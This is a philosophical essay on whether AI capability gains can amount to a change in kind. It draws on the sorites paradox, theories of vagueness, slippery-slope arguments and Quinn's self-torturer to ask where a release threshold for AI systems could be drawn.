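# Degree and Kind in AI Capabilities: Is There a Principled Threshold?

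## What is being asked when a gain in AI capability is called a change in kind?

Two things differ in degree when one has more of some property than the other, and in kind when one has a property the other lacks. Philosophers and biologists have long argued over this distinction, mostly about humans and animals, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. AI systems improve in small steps, but many people hold that at some point the improvement becomes a change in kind that calls for different treatment.

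Suppose regulators permit a company to release a model, and six months later the company has a version that scores two points higher on the usual tests. It would be odd to forbid the new version, since the two are nearly the same. But the same reasoning applies to each later version, and the twentieth may be able to do things that nobody would have permitted at the start. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, in which steps too small to matter lead from a clear case to its clear opposite. The practical question is at what point anyone may say stop. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised a version of this question on 30 November 2026, when he wrote, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will soon have to decide how far beyond human intelligence it will let AI go.

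### One phrase, several claims

Calling a gain in AI capability a "change in kind" can be a factual claim that the system now works or behaves in a new way, a moral claim that people now have new duties to the system or to those it affects, or a practical claim that a different rule should now apply. People often fail to distinguish these claims and so treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

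Freezing is a factual change with no moral weight, since we owe ice nothing that we did not owe water. Water at 5°C is only colder than water at 20°C, but at 0°C it freezes, and after a hard enough frost a pond can hold up a skater.

Coming of age changes a person's legal status suddenly, although her abilities develop gradually. In many countries she becomes an adult in law on her eighteenth birthday. Just after midnight she can sign a contract that she could not have signed ten minutes earlier, though her judgement is no better. Charles Darwin wrote in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874) that nobody can say at what age a child becomes capable of abstraction, because such powers develop "by imperceptible degrees". Legislatures still set an age of adulthood because banks and courts need a definite one.

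A moral change could also come before any change in the rules. The philosopher Mortimer Adler's lecture *The difference it makes* (1966) discusses the researcher John Lilly, who thought that people might soon hold two-way conversations with dolphins. The law at the time treated dolphins roughly like protected wildlife and pets. Lilly expected that as soon as a dolphin talked back, it would become an ethical problem and some people would insist on treating dolphins as humans, even though the law would not yet have changed.

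Adler used such cases to lay out the form of the argument. It needs both a normative premise (we ought to treat persons in certain ways, and never merely as means) and a factual premise (these beings are persons). Adler also applied it to machines, arguing that if a robot could take part in meaningful conversation, it would be a person by that fairly modest criterion, and people would owe it respect. Machines now converse in ordinary English, but most people have not drawn Adler's conclusion. Some deny that the conversation is meaningful. Others doubt that conversation was ever the right criterion. That dispute is about the normative premise, and further improvement in the machines will not settle it.

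Adler also held that without a difference in kind there can be no principled difference in treatment. If human beings stand above animals only in degree, he argued, then people who think themselves superior in degree to other people can justify using them as we use animals. That is a serious worry about the worth of persons, but the general claim goes too far. A doctor has a principled reason to give a heavier patient a larger dose of a drug, even though the patients differ only in weight. Similarly, stronger AI systems may warrant stricter rules even if their capabilities have not changed in kind, and those rules could tighten gradually. A change in kind would add a reason for the rules to change at one point rather than another.

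### Degree, kind and where to draw a line

In *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), Adler distinguished differences in degree from differences in kind. Two triangles of different area differ in degree, as do a long and a short runway. A triangle and a circle differ in kind because a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Two things differ in kind if even one such property is present in one and absent in the other.

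Two things are best said to differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks and that calls for a different description, explanation or treatment. If any property counted, a difference in degree would become a difference in kind as soon as someone named a number. A runway of 2,001 metres would differ in kind from one of 1,999 metres just because it is over 2,000 metres long. Being long enough for a loaded airliner to take off is a property that meets the definition, because an airport with such a runway can run services that an airport without one cannot.

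The airliner also illustrates a principled cutoff, meaning a boundary set for a reason that would not support a different boundary equally well. For a given aircraft, load and weather, the physics of take-off determines the shortest runway that is long enough. A stipulated line, such as the age of majority, is a boundary that someone chooses from a range of defensible places because people need a line somewhere. The case for eighteen would support seventeen or nineteen almost as well, but it would not support four or forty.

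Adler also distinguished between "superficial" differences in kind, which result from an underlying difference in degree, and "radical" ones, which do not. Ice, water and steam differ superficially, because they consist of the same molecules moving more or less vigorously. Adler conceded that someone would be able to explain away any radical difference he could think of below the human level. The word "superficial" is a little misleading, since such differences can still matter in practice, as when ice supports a skater and water does not. Developers get stronger models largely by adding more of the same ingredients, so any resulting change in kind will probably be superficial in Adler's sense. The common remark that a new model is "only" the old one with more computing power therefore counts against a radical difference but not against a superficial one.

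### How developers make and test a model

Developers build current models in two main stages. In pretraining, a program repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly each time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software. A grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the numbers towards whatever scored higher. Both stages use computing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described in a 2025 talk, *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, how performance rises predictably as developers put more computing power and data into each stage. The gains come increasingly from refinement after pretraining, according to heise's *AI Safety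 Report 2026*, a summary of that year's international expert assessment. Researchers measure the result with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually a list of right answers, that yields a percentage.

The newsletter Understanding AI has collected the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam released in 2020. Guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Nothing in these scores marks a boundary. The largest gain, 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, might reflect a new way of working, or it might reflect the long interval and much more training between the two releases. The last gains are small mainly because scores were nearing the ceiling. A percentage can only go up or down, so every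 gain on a benchmark looks like a gain in degree, whatever caused it.

People who agree on the data can still disagree about whether a gain in capability is a change in kind. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes two ways to read the same scaling data. Realists think intelligence is a single general capacity, so they can read a sudden jump in scores as a leap in reasoning. Pluralists think it is a collection of abilities tied to particular settings, so for them the jump need not be a leap in anything general. More data will not resolve this disagreement, and the question is harder still because AI systems are superhuman at some tasks while failing at very basic ones, a pattern *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "jagged intelligence". It is therefore safer to ask whether a particular ability has changed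 in kind than whether a whole system has.

### Darwin and the animal mind

The longest-running version of the dispute concerns animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the gap between the lowest human mind and the highest animal mind immense. He imagined an ape admitting that it could crack nuts with a stone but could not shape the stone into a tool, let alone solve a mathematical problem. He still concluded that the difference is "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity, reason and other faculties appear in animals in at least a rudimentary form. If some powers, such as self-consciousness, are unique to humans, Darwin thought they might be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties.

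That last suggestion allows for more than the famous sentence does, since a new power that appears because older ones have grown is what Adler meant by a superficial difference in kind. Darwin went further on conscience. In the chapter reprinted in 2009 as *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, he proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. So he denied any break in the underlying causes but still expected a large enough gain in intellect to produce something of great moral importance.

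Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, replied that biological continuity hides an equally deep discontinuity in how minds function. They argued that animals learn about relations they can perceive, but only human beings reason systematically about relations between relations. Among other evidence, they cite a 2001 experiment with two baboons and two people. The subjects saw a sample of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to pick the other array that showed the same relation. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to 2 icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the icons were the same, but fell to chance when they differed.

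Penn and colleagues explained this by proposing that the baboons respond to the amount of variety in a display, measured as entropy. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so 16 different icons give 4 bits and 2 give 1, which is much closer to the 0 bits of a display of identical icons. People mostly sort displays into those with no variety and those with any. Subjects who had passed the same test were apparently doing different things, and the difference showed only when the test was changed.

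Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent, and that we should infer this from their behaviour, as we do with other people. When Daily Nous reported the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. Such a table could not be built in practice, but the objection shows that whether a system works in a new way and whether it behaves in a new way are separate factual questions. How a system works may matter most for its moral status, but behaviour is probably enough for a rule about dangerous uses, since a look-up table that listed working cyberattacks would be as dangerous as a mind that invented them.

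According to MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), most commentators in the same journal opposed Penn and colleagues, and several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Penn and colleagues had written of a discontinuity "in the degree" to which minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rule, so it is unclear how far they disagreed with Darwin. Thomas Suddendorf's *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) gave the simplest reply, that the gap looks like a break because all the closely related species in between have died out. In AI, the intermediate models are recent and testers have scores for many of them, so missing ancestors cannot explain an apparent break, and anyone who believes in a break has to find it between closely related models.

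### Anderson's "More Is Different"

Physics offers a clearer case of a difference in degree producing a difference in kind. In *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large assemblies of particles behave. His example was superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

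The simplest illustration in Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the tip, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape, weighs twice as much and flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and its flipping has not been observed at a measurable rate, although theory implies that it would happen in time. For sugar, which has about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes twists the same way and stays that way. Chemists have to describe a sugar by its handedness, so this is a difference in kind, even though the same physical laws apply to every molecule in the series.

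Anderson also noted that a phase transition such as freezing is mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Real objects approach that limit, but there is no rigorous way to define a shape for three, four or ten particles. He warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biology or culture. His essay establishes that more can be different, but for machine learning this is only a possibility to investigate. Anderson closed with the story in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Hemingway answers that they have more money. He offered it as an example of quantity turning into quality, though Hemingway's answer can just as easily be taken to mean that the difference is only one of degree.

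### What would count as a yes or a no

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposed five tests for whether AI has left the path of earlier technologies. The first three are whether simple scaling formulas still predict performance, whether systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm. The other two are whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. These tests are sensible, but they address the factual and practical claims, not what anyone might owe to an AI system. Performance that matches forecasts also does not by itself rule out a change in kind, since the freezing of water is predictable and is still a change in kind.

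To establish that a gain in AI capability is a change in kind, someone has to name a property and show that systems past some point have it and systems short of that point lack it. "More capable" is not such a property. It is also necessary to explain why the property affects our duties or rules. For the cutoff to be principled, that explanation has to justify drawing the line at that point and not slightly to either side.

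If the answer is a full no, every property anyone proposes would grow by degrees and the reasons for caution would grow with it, so no part of the range would stand out. Rules for AI would then look like the doctor's dose. A mixed answer is that systems far apart do differ in kind, but the reason that separates them leaves a wide range of defensible places for the boundary, so whoever writes the rule has to stipulate one. Chen and colleagues take roughly this view of general intelligence. They wrote that human beings plainly have it, that a pocket calculator plainly lacks it, and that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary".

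## Does the lack of a sharp line mean there is no real difference?

Many people are suspicious of views like Chen and colleagues', which combine a plain difference with an arbitrary threshold. They reason that if no single improvement makes the difference, then no number of improvements can, so the apparent gap between the two ends is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), this argument is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the word *sorites* comes from the Greek for a heap.

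### A heap of sand and a thousand AI systems

In its simplest form the argument consists of one plain fact and a very long chain of "if" statements:

1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. If a million grains make a heap, then 999,999 grains make a heap.
3. If 999,999 grains make a heap, then 999,998 grains make a heap.
4. And so on, one grain at a time, down to: if two grains make a heap, then one grain makes a heap.
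5. Therefore one grain of sand makes a heap.

The argument uses only one rule, which goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and applies it 999,999 times. All the "if" statements follow from one general claim, the tolerance premise, that removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. The philosopher Crispin Wright used the word "tolerance" in the 1970s for the way a tiny change seems never to affect whether a word like "heap" applies.

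The argument works on any series in which the items are ordered along the relevant scale, neighbouring items are nearly the same, and the description fits the first item but not the last. For example, 1,000 AI systems could be ranked from system 1, a spelling checker, to system 1,000, which outperforms all of humanity put together, with each so little better than the one before it that no ordinary test would tell them apart. An official has to decide which of them companies may release. She accepts that releasing system 1 is acceptable and that, if releasing any system in the row is acceptable, so is releasing the next. Applying the second premise 999 times, she has to accept the release of system 1,000.

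A colleague starts at the other end, with system 1,000. He thinks releasing it is unacceptable, at least until someone shows how people would keep control of it. He also thinks that if releasing a system is unacceptable, so is releasing the one just before it, since the two are practically the same. Repeating this step 999 times leads him to conclude that releasing system 1, a spelling checker, is unacceptable too.

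Together, the two arguments "prove" that everything is permitted and that nothing is. Their second premises are equivalent, because "if 499 is acceptable, so is 500" and "if 500 is unacceptable, so is 499" both rule out only the case in which 499 is acceptable and 500 is not. So anyone who tells the official that she cannot object to system 500 because she let system 499 through is relying on a claim that could equally be used to ban system 1.

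One way out is to deny the starting point. Some opponents of abortion argue that if it were permissible just after conception, tiny steps would make it permissible just before birth, so it cannot be permissible just after conception either. Asgeirsson pointed out in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that anyone who keeps the tolerance premise and denies the starting point has to do the same with every such series, and will end up holding that nothing is permissible.

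The remaining option is to reject the tolerance premise. The logician George Boolos observed that people ought to find this easy, because the premise directly implies absurdities such as "if releasing system 1 is acceptable, so is releasing system 1,000". But if it is false that every acceptable system is followed by another acceptable one, then some acceptable system seems to be followed by an unacceptable one, and this looks like the sharp line that nobody can find. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, used the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds and gains an ounce at a time until he has put on 400 pounds. She warned that giving up the tolerance premise does not by itself solve the paradox, and that someone still has to explain what is true in its place.

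### What each theory of vagueness gives up

**Epistemicism.** Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, accepts that there is a sharp line. On his view, some system, perhaps number 487, is the last acceptable one, and number 488 is unacceptable, but nobody can find out where the change comes. A word's boundary depends on how all its speakers use it, in a way too intricate for anyone to trace. Williamson also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, so someone who happened to name the right system would be right only by luck, since she could not have told it from its neighbours.

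Suppose the official is sure that the last acceptable system is somewhere from 300 to 699, and thinks each position equally likely. System 500 then has an even chance of being unacceptable. Suppose also that wrongly releasing a system does 99 times as much harm as rightly releasing one does good. She should then release a system only if the chance that it is unacceptable is below one in a hundred, so the last one she should release is system 303. These figures are invented, but she should stop well short of the middle whenever the harm is well above the benefit.

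The calculation assumes that something bad begins at the line, which is doubtful for a word like "acceptable". If the danger grows smoothly, system 488 is hardly worse than system 487, even if the word's hidden boundary lies between them. The philosopher Hartry Field has similarly complained that no rational man can fear he has just passed the threshold into being old. Epistemicists answer that someone who bets, for each place in turn, that the boundary is not there must lose one of the bets, so he ought to give each place some small probability. That seems right, but it does not show that the official should care about losing. She has good reason to fear a hidden physical threshold, such as the load at which a bridge gives way, but it is harder to see why she should fear a hidden line in the meaning of a word.

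The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* offers her a more useful point with an example about a ferry. An owner who concedes that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that he does not know it is seaworthy, and he may not go on believing that it is. Likewise, if the rule requires companies to show that a system is safe, "system 500 is borderline" is a poor argument for releasing it.

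**Supervaluationism.** Kit Fine gave the classic account of this theory in 1975. It holds that a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "acceptable" makes system 412 the last acceptable one, and others make it 500 or 561, but none makes it 3 or 990. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening. "There is a last acceptable system" is therefore true, since every sharpening has one. "System 500 is the last acceptable system" is true on one sharpening and false on the others, so it is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise is false on every sharpening and therefore false, although nobody can point to a step at which it fails.

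Supervaluationists say that there is a last acceptable system but deny that there is a sharp threshold, which many philosophers find slippery. The logic is awkward because it allows "some system is the last" to be true when "system *n* is the last" is true for no number. But it describes the official's position rather well. The meaning of "acceptable" does not settle whether system 500 qualifies, so she may release it or refuse it. She may not release 500 and refuse 499, because every sharpening that lets in 500 also lets in 499. She also may not draw the line at 3, which is outside the admissible range. Any line she draws within that range is a stipulation, and if someone asks why she did not choose 499, she can honestly answer that she had to choose somewhere around there.

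Fine later changed his mind, arguing in 2020 that no case is borderline in itself, only relative to a range of cases. People who go through a whole series have to suspend judgement somewhere, but they don't have to do so at any particular item. The Stanford entry on vagueness compares borderline status to the bubble in a spirit level, which moves about but never disappears. On this later view, the official should not permanently label system 500 "unclear", because someone who studied it by itself might reach a good verdict.

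On degree theories, truth comes in amounts between 0 and 1, and "releasing this system is acceptable" might be 0.8 true. The tolerance premise is then almost true, and the paradox comes from treating it as completely true. On a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" falls short of full truth by exactly as much as B is less true than A. If acceptability falls evenly from 1 at system 1 to about 0 at system 1,000, each of the 999 steps loses about 0.001, so each "if" statement is about 0.999 true. A statement that is 0.999 true seems unobjectionable, but each time we use one, the conclusion is about 0.001 less true than the premise it came from, and the losses add up. A different rule, from Joseph Goguen's work in 1969, multiplies the degrees instead of subtracting the shortfalls.

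| System | Steps taken | Truth left if the losses add up | Truth left if the degrees multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 500 | 499 | 0.501 | 0.607 |
| 901 | 900 | 0.100 | 0.406 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.368 |

Adding up the losses leaves almost no truth in the claim that releasing system 1,000 is acceptable, which matches common sense. Multiplying leaves the claim more than a third true, which is too much. A defender of multiplication would have to say that some of the "if" statements are well below 0.999 true. Degree theorists can therefore explain neatly how the argument goes wrong, but their explanation depends on a rule and on numbers that themselves need justification. They also replace one sharp line with infinitely many, and Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". One of these new lines, for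 example, separates statements that are exactly 0.5 true from statements that are slightly truer.

If the claim that system 500 is acceptable is about half true, the natural response is a half-measure. The official might let a few vetted customers use it under close monitoring, and relax or tighten the conditions for other systems along the row. This works like the doctor's dose, and it is probably the best practical idea that any of the theories suggests. She should not read 0.5 as an even chance of disaster, though, because a degree of truth is not a probability. And if the law only lets her answer yes or no, she has to draw another line by picking the degree at which she says yes.

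Hans Kamp, who founded contextualism in 1981, thought that each "if" statement is true when someone considers it, but that the general premise is false. What a vague word covers shifts with the setting, and comparing two neighbouring cases is enough to shift it. Contextualists use the example of the horizon. It is more than one metre away, and it is still more than one metre away from someone who has walked a metre towards it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the horizon is a billion metres away.

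Diana Raffman, another contextualist, predicted that people working along such a series will at some point switch, say from "blue" to "green", and that if they then turn back, they will call some patches green that they had just called blue. She and two psychologists ran the experiment and found this pattern. If officials behave in the same way, one who works up from system 1 will probably approve system 500 and one who works down from system 1,000 will probably refuse it on the same evidence, because the first compares it with system 499 and the second with system 501. The obvious remedy is to compare each system with a fixed standard, such as a written list of what an acceptable system must be unable to do.

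Sainsbury has also objected that the paradox would survive even if a person read the "if" statements in random order and so felt no pressure to treat neighbours alike. This is a good objection to contextualism as a solution to the paradox. The official could also use random ordering as a simple check, by having a panel judge the systems in shuffled order and comparing its verdicts with hers.

Raffman later adopted a different theory, on which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. For example, a competent speaker describing ballerinas may stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31½, and someone who stops elsewhere in that region makes no mistake. Choosing one of these stopping places is very close to stipulating a line.

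The theories disagree about logic and what truth is, but none of their defenders concludes that system 1 and system 1,000 are alike. A minority of philosophers do accept that sort of conclusion. Peter Unger, for example, argued in 1979 that, strictly speaking, nothing is a heap and nobody is bald. Even his argument would not justify releasing system 1,000, because by the same reasoning no system is acceptable.

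Adding a middle category for unclear cases does not remove the sorites paradox, as Rizzo and Whitman (2003) explained in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. The border between the clear cases and the unclear ones is itself vague, so a new sorites argument can start there. A middle category may still be useful, for instance to trigger a closer look, but somebody has to decide where it begins.

### Two kinds of slippery slope

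People who object to releasing system 500 are often worried about what comes after it, not about system 500 itself. Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguished two such arguments. In the "horrible result" argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. Williams's example was research on spare embryos from in vitro fertilization. Opponents predicted that the period in which scientists may experiment on embryos would be extended until they were experimenting on well-developed ones. In the "arbitrary result" argument, the objection is to the slope itself, because wherever people stop, they could as well have stopped somewhere else.

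In the AI series, "if you release 500 you will end up releasing 1,000" is a horrible-result argument, a prediction that needs evidence about how officials, companies and voters behave. "If you stop at 500, you could as well have stopped at 501" is an arbitrary-result argument. It is true, but it is a weak objection if people have a good reason to stop somewhere in that region. The usual comparison, found in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, is with speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30, but nobody thinks this is a reason to have no limit, or a limit of 90.

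Williams distinguished reasonable stopping points from effective ones, because people may not keep to a line even if it is sensible. Rizzo and Whitman gave examples. A rule that patients may end their own lives but doctors may not do it for them is reasonable, but it may be ineffective once people notice that some patients are physically unable to act. A fourteen-day limit on embryo research is effective because it is so clear, but Rizzo and Whitman thought it largely arbitrary, since a fifteen-day embryo is hardly different from a fourteen-day one.

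The 14-day limit on embryo research shows that a reasonable but partly arbitrary line can hold for a long time. According to *Eroding Lines in Embryo Research and Abortion*, Mary Warnock defended the limit on the ground that an embryo can divide into twins until about then, so it is still open how many people it will become. Critics answered that many other biological milestones would have served. There was a reason to draw a line in that region, but someone still had to choose the day. Britain put the limit into law in 1990 and kept it for more than thirty years, despite the prediction that it would creep upwards. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* records the complaint that supporters of the slippery-slope argument offer little evidence and ignore the effect of regulation. This is only one case, however, and there is now a serious debate about extending the limit.

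Decisions can still slide from one extreme to the other in well-understood ways. Rizzo and Whitman described one using a scale from 0 to 1, on which 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Suppose judges treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart, and they take the action in a case at 0.95. They follow that precedent in a case at 0.9, then at 0.85, then at 0.8, and so on until they are taking the action at 0.1. Each decision is consistent with the one before, but the judges wrongly assume that if the first case is similar to the second and the second to the third, then the first is similar to the third. The direction of the slide depends on which cases arrive first, so judges who began near 0 would slide towards never acting. Developers build weak AI systems before strong ones, so an official who works from precedent will slide towards permission.

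Williams took an illustration from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Han van Meegeren forged Vermeers that became steadily worse, but experts went on accepting them because they compared each new one with a set of "Vermeers" that already included the earlier forgeries. It became obvious how bad the forgeries were only when someone removed them all from the set. The mechanism also has some experimental support. Adam Corner and colleagues asked people whether a region had enough species of wild animal to deserve the status of Outstanding Natural Beauty. Some of those who said no changed their minds when they heard that a region with a similar number had received it. The categories in that experiment rested on simple counts, and moral judgements may be harder to shift.

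Rizzo and Whitman doubted that an arbitrary rule gives complete protection, because the slide can start again when people argue about the rule itself. Their example is a state that allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 71 or more. Sooner or later someone asks why 70 should be different, and a legislature that knows its number is arbitrary may not hold firm. The worry is fair, and the legislature should be ready to answer that it never claimed 70 was different and that it would face the same question wherever it put the line.

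Asgeirsson concludes that slippery-slope arguments fail if they depend on the sorites paradox itself, and that the respectable ones depend on evidence about what people will probably do next. Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who turns up a painful device one imperceptible notch at a time, resembles a sorites case, but Asgeirsson denies that it is one. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, David Enoch playfully replies that these arguments rely on our being bad at sticking to distinctions. But we are also bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so by the same reasoning we should never start using them.

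### Is a vague distinction still a distinction?

The claim that a vague distinction is no distinction is important in the debate about human enhancement. Many people think that doctors may treat illness but should be wary of improving healthy people, and their critics answer that nobody can say where therapy stops and enhancement starts. The philosopher Patrick Lin described some borderline cases in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2009). A vaccination cures no existing disease, so it looks like an enhancement of the immune system, but most people class it with medicine. If an accident leaves a genius with an average IQ, a drug that restored her intelligence might count as therapy or as enhancement. The American military gives soldiers stimulants to counter lack of sleep, which might restore their normal readiness or make them better soldiers.

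Lin replied that we cannot say which grain's removal turns a heap into less than a heap, but it would be wrong to conclude that heaps do not exist. It would be just as hasty, he argued, to conclude that therapy and enhancement are the same. He is clearly right about this. Inferring "no difference" from "no clear line" would also imply that childhood is no different from adulthood, or day from night. His other argument, that without the distinction it would be too easy to conclude that all enhancement is permissible, is weaker. If the distinction were empty, the ease of reaching that conclusion would be no reason to keep it.

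Lin's cases also differ somewhat from the heap, because no series of tiny steps connects a broken leg to a vaccination. They are hard because "therapy" has more than one test, such as whether there is a disease to cure and whether the treatment returns someone to normal, and here the tests give different results. For the injured genius, the answer depends on whether "normal" means normal for her or normal for human beings. Although thinking more about heaps won't settle where one begins, whoever writes the rule can settle her case by choosing one of these meanings.

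Critics of the distinction would do better to argue that its two sides do not differ in any morally important way than to argue that the line between them is vague. For example, some defenders of drugs that improve thinking argue that schools already improve children's thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, so there is no good reason to forbid improving it by acting directly on the brain. If this argument is right, it would still be right if the line between teaching and drugs were sharp. If it is wrong, it is because drugs and small classes differ in some relevant respect, such as their risks or who controls them, and a blurry line would not remove that difference. Whether a line is sharp is a separate question from whether it matters, and this also applies to the line between moderate and radical enhancement.

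A vague word can still be hard to use in practice. "General intelligence" is a harder case than "heap" because people disagree about what to measure. In 2023, a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), most of those who argued about the report agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Researchers had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades earlier. "Human-level" has the same problem. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) emphasises, people vary enormously in their abilities, education and tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine them. An official who wrote either phrase into a rule would be unable to apply it to intermediate systems, and two officials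 might not even agree on how to rank the systems.

Real systems do not form a single ranking, because their abilities are so uneven. Comparing two of them can be like deciding which of two reddish patches is redder when one is brighter and the other has the purer hue. This is a good reason to doubt that "system 500" describes anything a company will ever build, but we can still draw distinctions. Once the official picks one ability she cares about, such as finding security holes in software, she can put the systems in order again, with clear cases at both ends and a blurred region between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises forecasters to state exactly what they are predicting and to follow several abilities instead of waiting for one threshold.

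## Can every small step be acceptable when the whole series is not?

An official with a precise rule about one AI ability can still go wrong one step at a time. She may know exactly how good each system is at finding security holes. If each is barely better at this than the last and a little more useful, she may approve every one and end up approving a system she would have rejected at the start. Solving the sorites paradox would not help her, because her mistake comes from how she chooses, not from a vague word.

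### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), quoted in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015), sets out the standard version of this problem. A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each adds so little current that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out all the settings and compare them. The dial then goes back to where it was, and he can either stay there or move up one setting and receive $10,000. He may never move back down.

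If he moves up every week, he reaches the last setting after just over nineteen years, with $10 million and so much pain that he would give back all the money to turn the device off. White points out that the pain need not be very intense at any moment for him to want this, because it will last for the rest of his life.

It is hard to say where he went wrong. Each week the higher setting feels the same and pays $10,000, so he prefers it. He also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, since no fortune would make up for a life of agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the result as a preference loop: he likes 1 better than 0, 2 better than 1, and so on up to 1,000, and then likes 0 better than 1,000. His preferences are intransitive, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. If he follows them one pair at a time, he ends up at a setting he would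 pay to leave, although his tastes never changed and nobody deceived him. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, because one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but many bites do.

### The averaging argument

Suppose the pain at setting 1,000 amounts to a harm of size H. The 1,000 steps together added that harm, so the average step added H/1,000. If H is more than zero, at least one step did harm. The same reasoning applies when each step also brings a benefit. If the man is worse off overall at the end than at the beginning, at least one step must have made him worse off overall.

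He would return all $10 million to be rid of the pain, so the pain is at least as bad for him as losing that sum. The average step therefore does him at least $10,000 worth of harm, which is as much as he is paid to take it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, suppose that such a person would even pay extra to be rid of the pain, in which case the average harm is greater than the payment.

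He can't tell from the average which steps to refuse, because he also needs to know how the harm grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the step to setting *n* does him $32 × *n* worth of harm, so that the harm is $32 for the first step and $32,000 for the last.

| Setting | Money received | Harm of the latest step | Total harm | Better or worse off than at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $3,200 | $161,600 | +$838,400 |
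| 300 | $3,000,000 | $9,600 | $1,444,800 | +$1,555,200 |
| 312 | $3,120,000 | $9,984 | $1,562,496 | +$1,557,504 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $16,000 | $4,008,000 | +$992,000 |
| 624 | $6,240,000 | $19,968 | $6,240,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $32,000 | $16,016,000 | −$6,016,000 |

He does best to stop at 312, because the next step would do $10,016 worth of harm for $10,000. If he only checks that he is still better off than at the start, he will go on for about another 300 weeks, and each one will leave him worse off than the week before. But he does not need to find the exact peak, because stopping at 300 costs him only about $2,300, less than a quarter of one week's payment.

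Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, reaches a peak by a different argument. He assumes that every step adds the same amount of pain, but that each further $10,000 means less to the man as he gets richer. He notes that economists reason the same way when they look for the best level of pollution. On this view the puzzle rests on a false premise, because a rational man would not always prefer the next setting.

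Even if the man cannot tell neighbouring settings apart, it does not follow that they feel the same. If setting 1 felt exactly like setting 0, setting 2 exactly like setting 1, and so on, setting 1,000 would feel exactly like no current at all.

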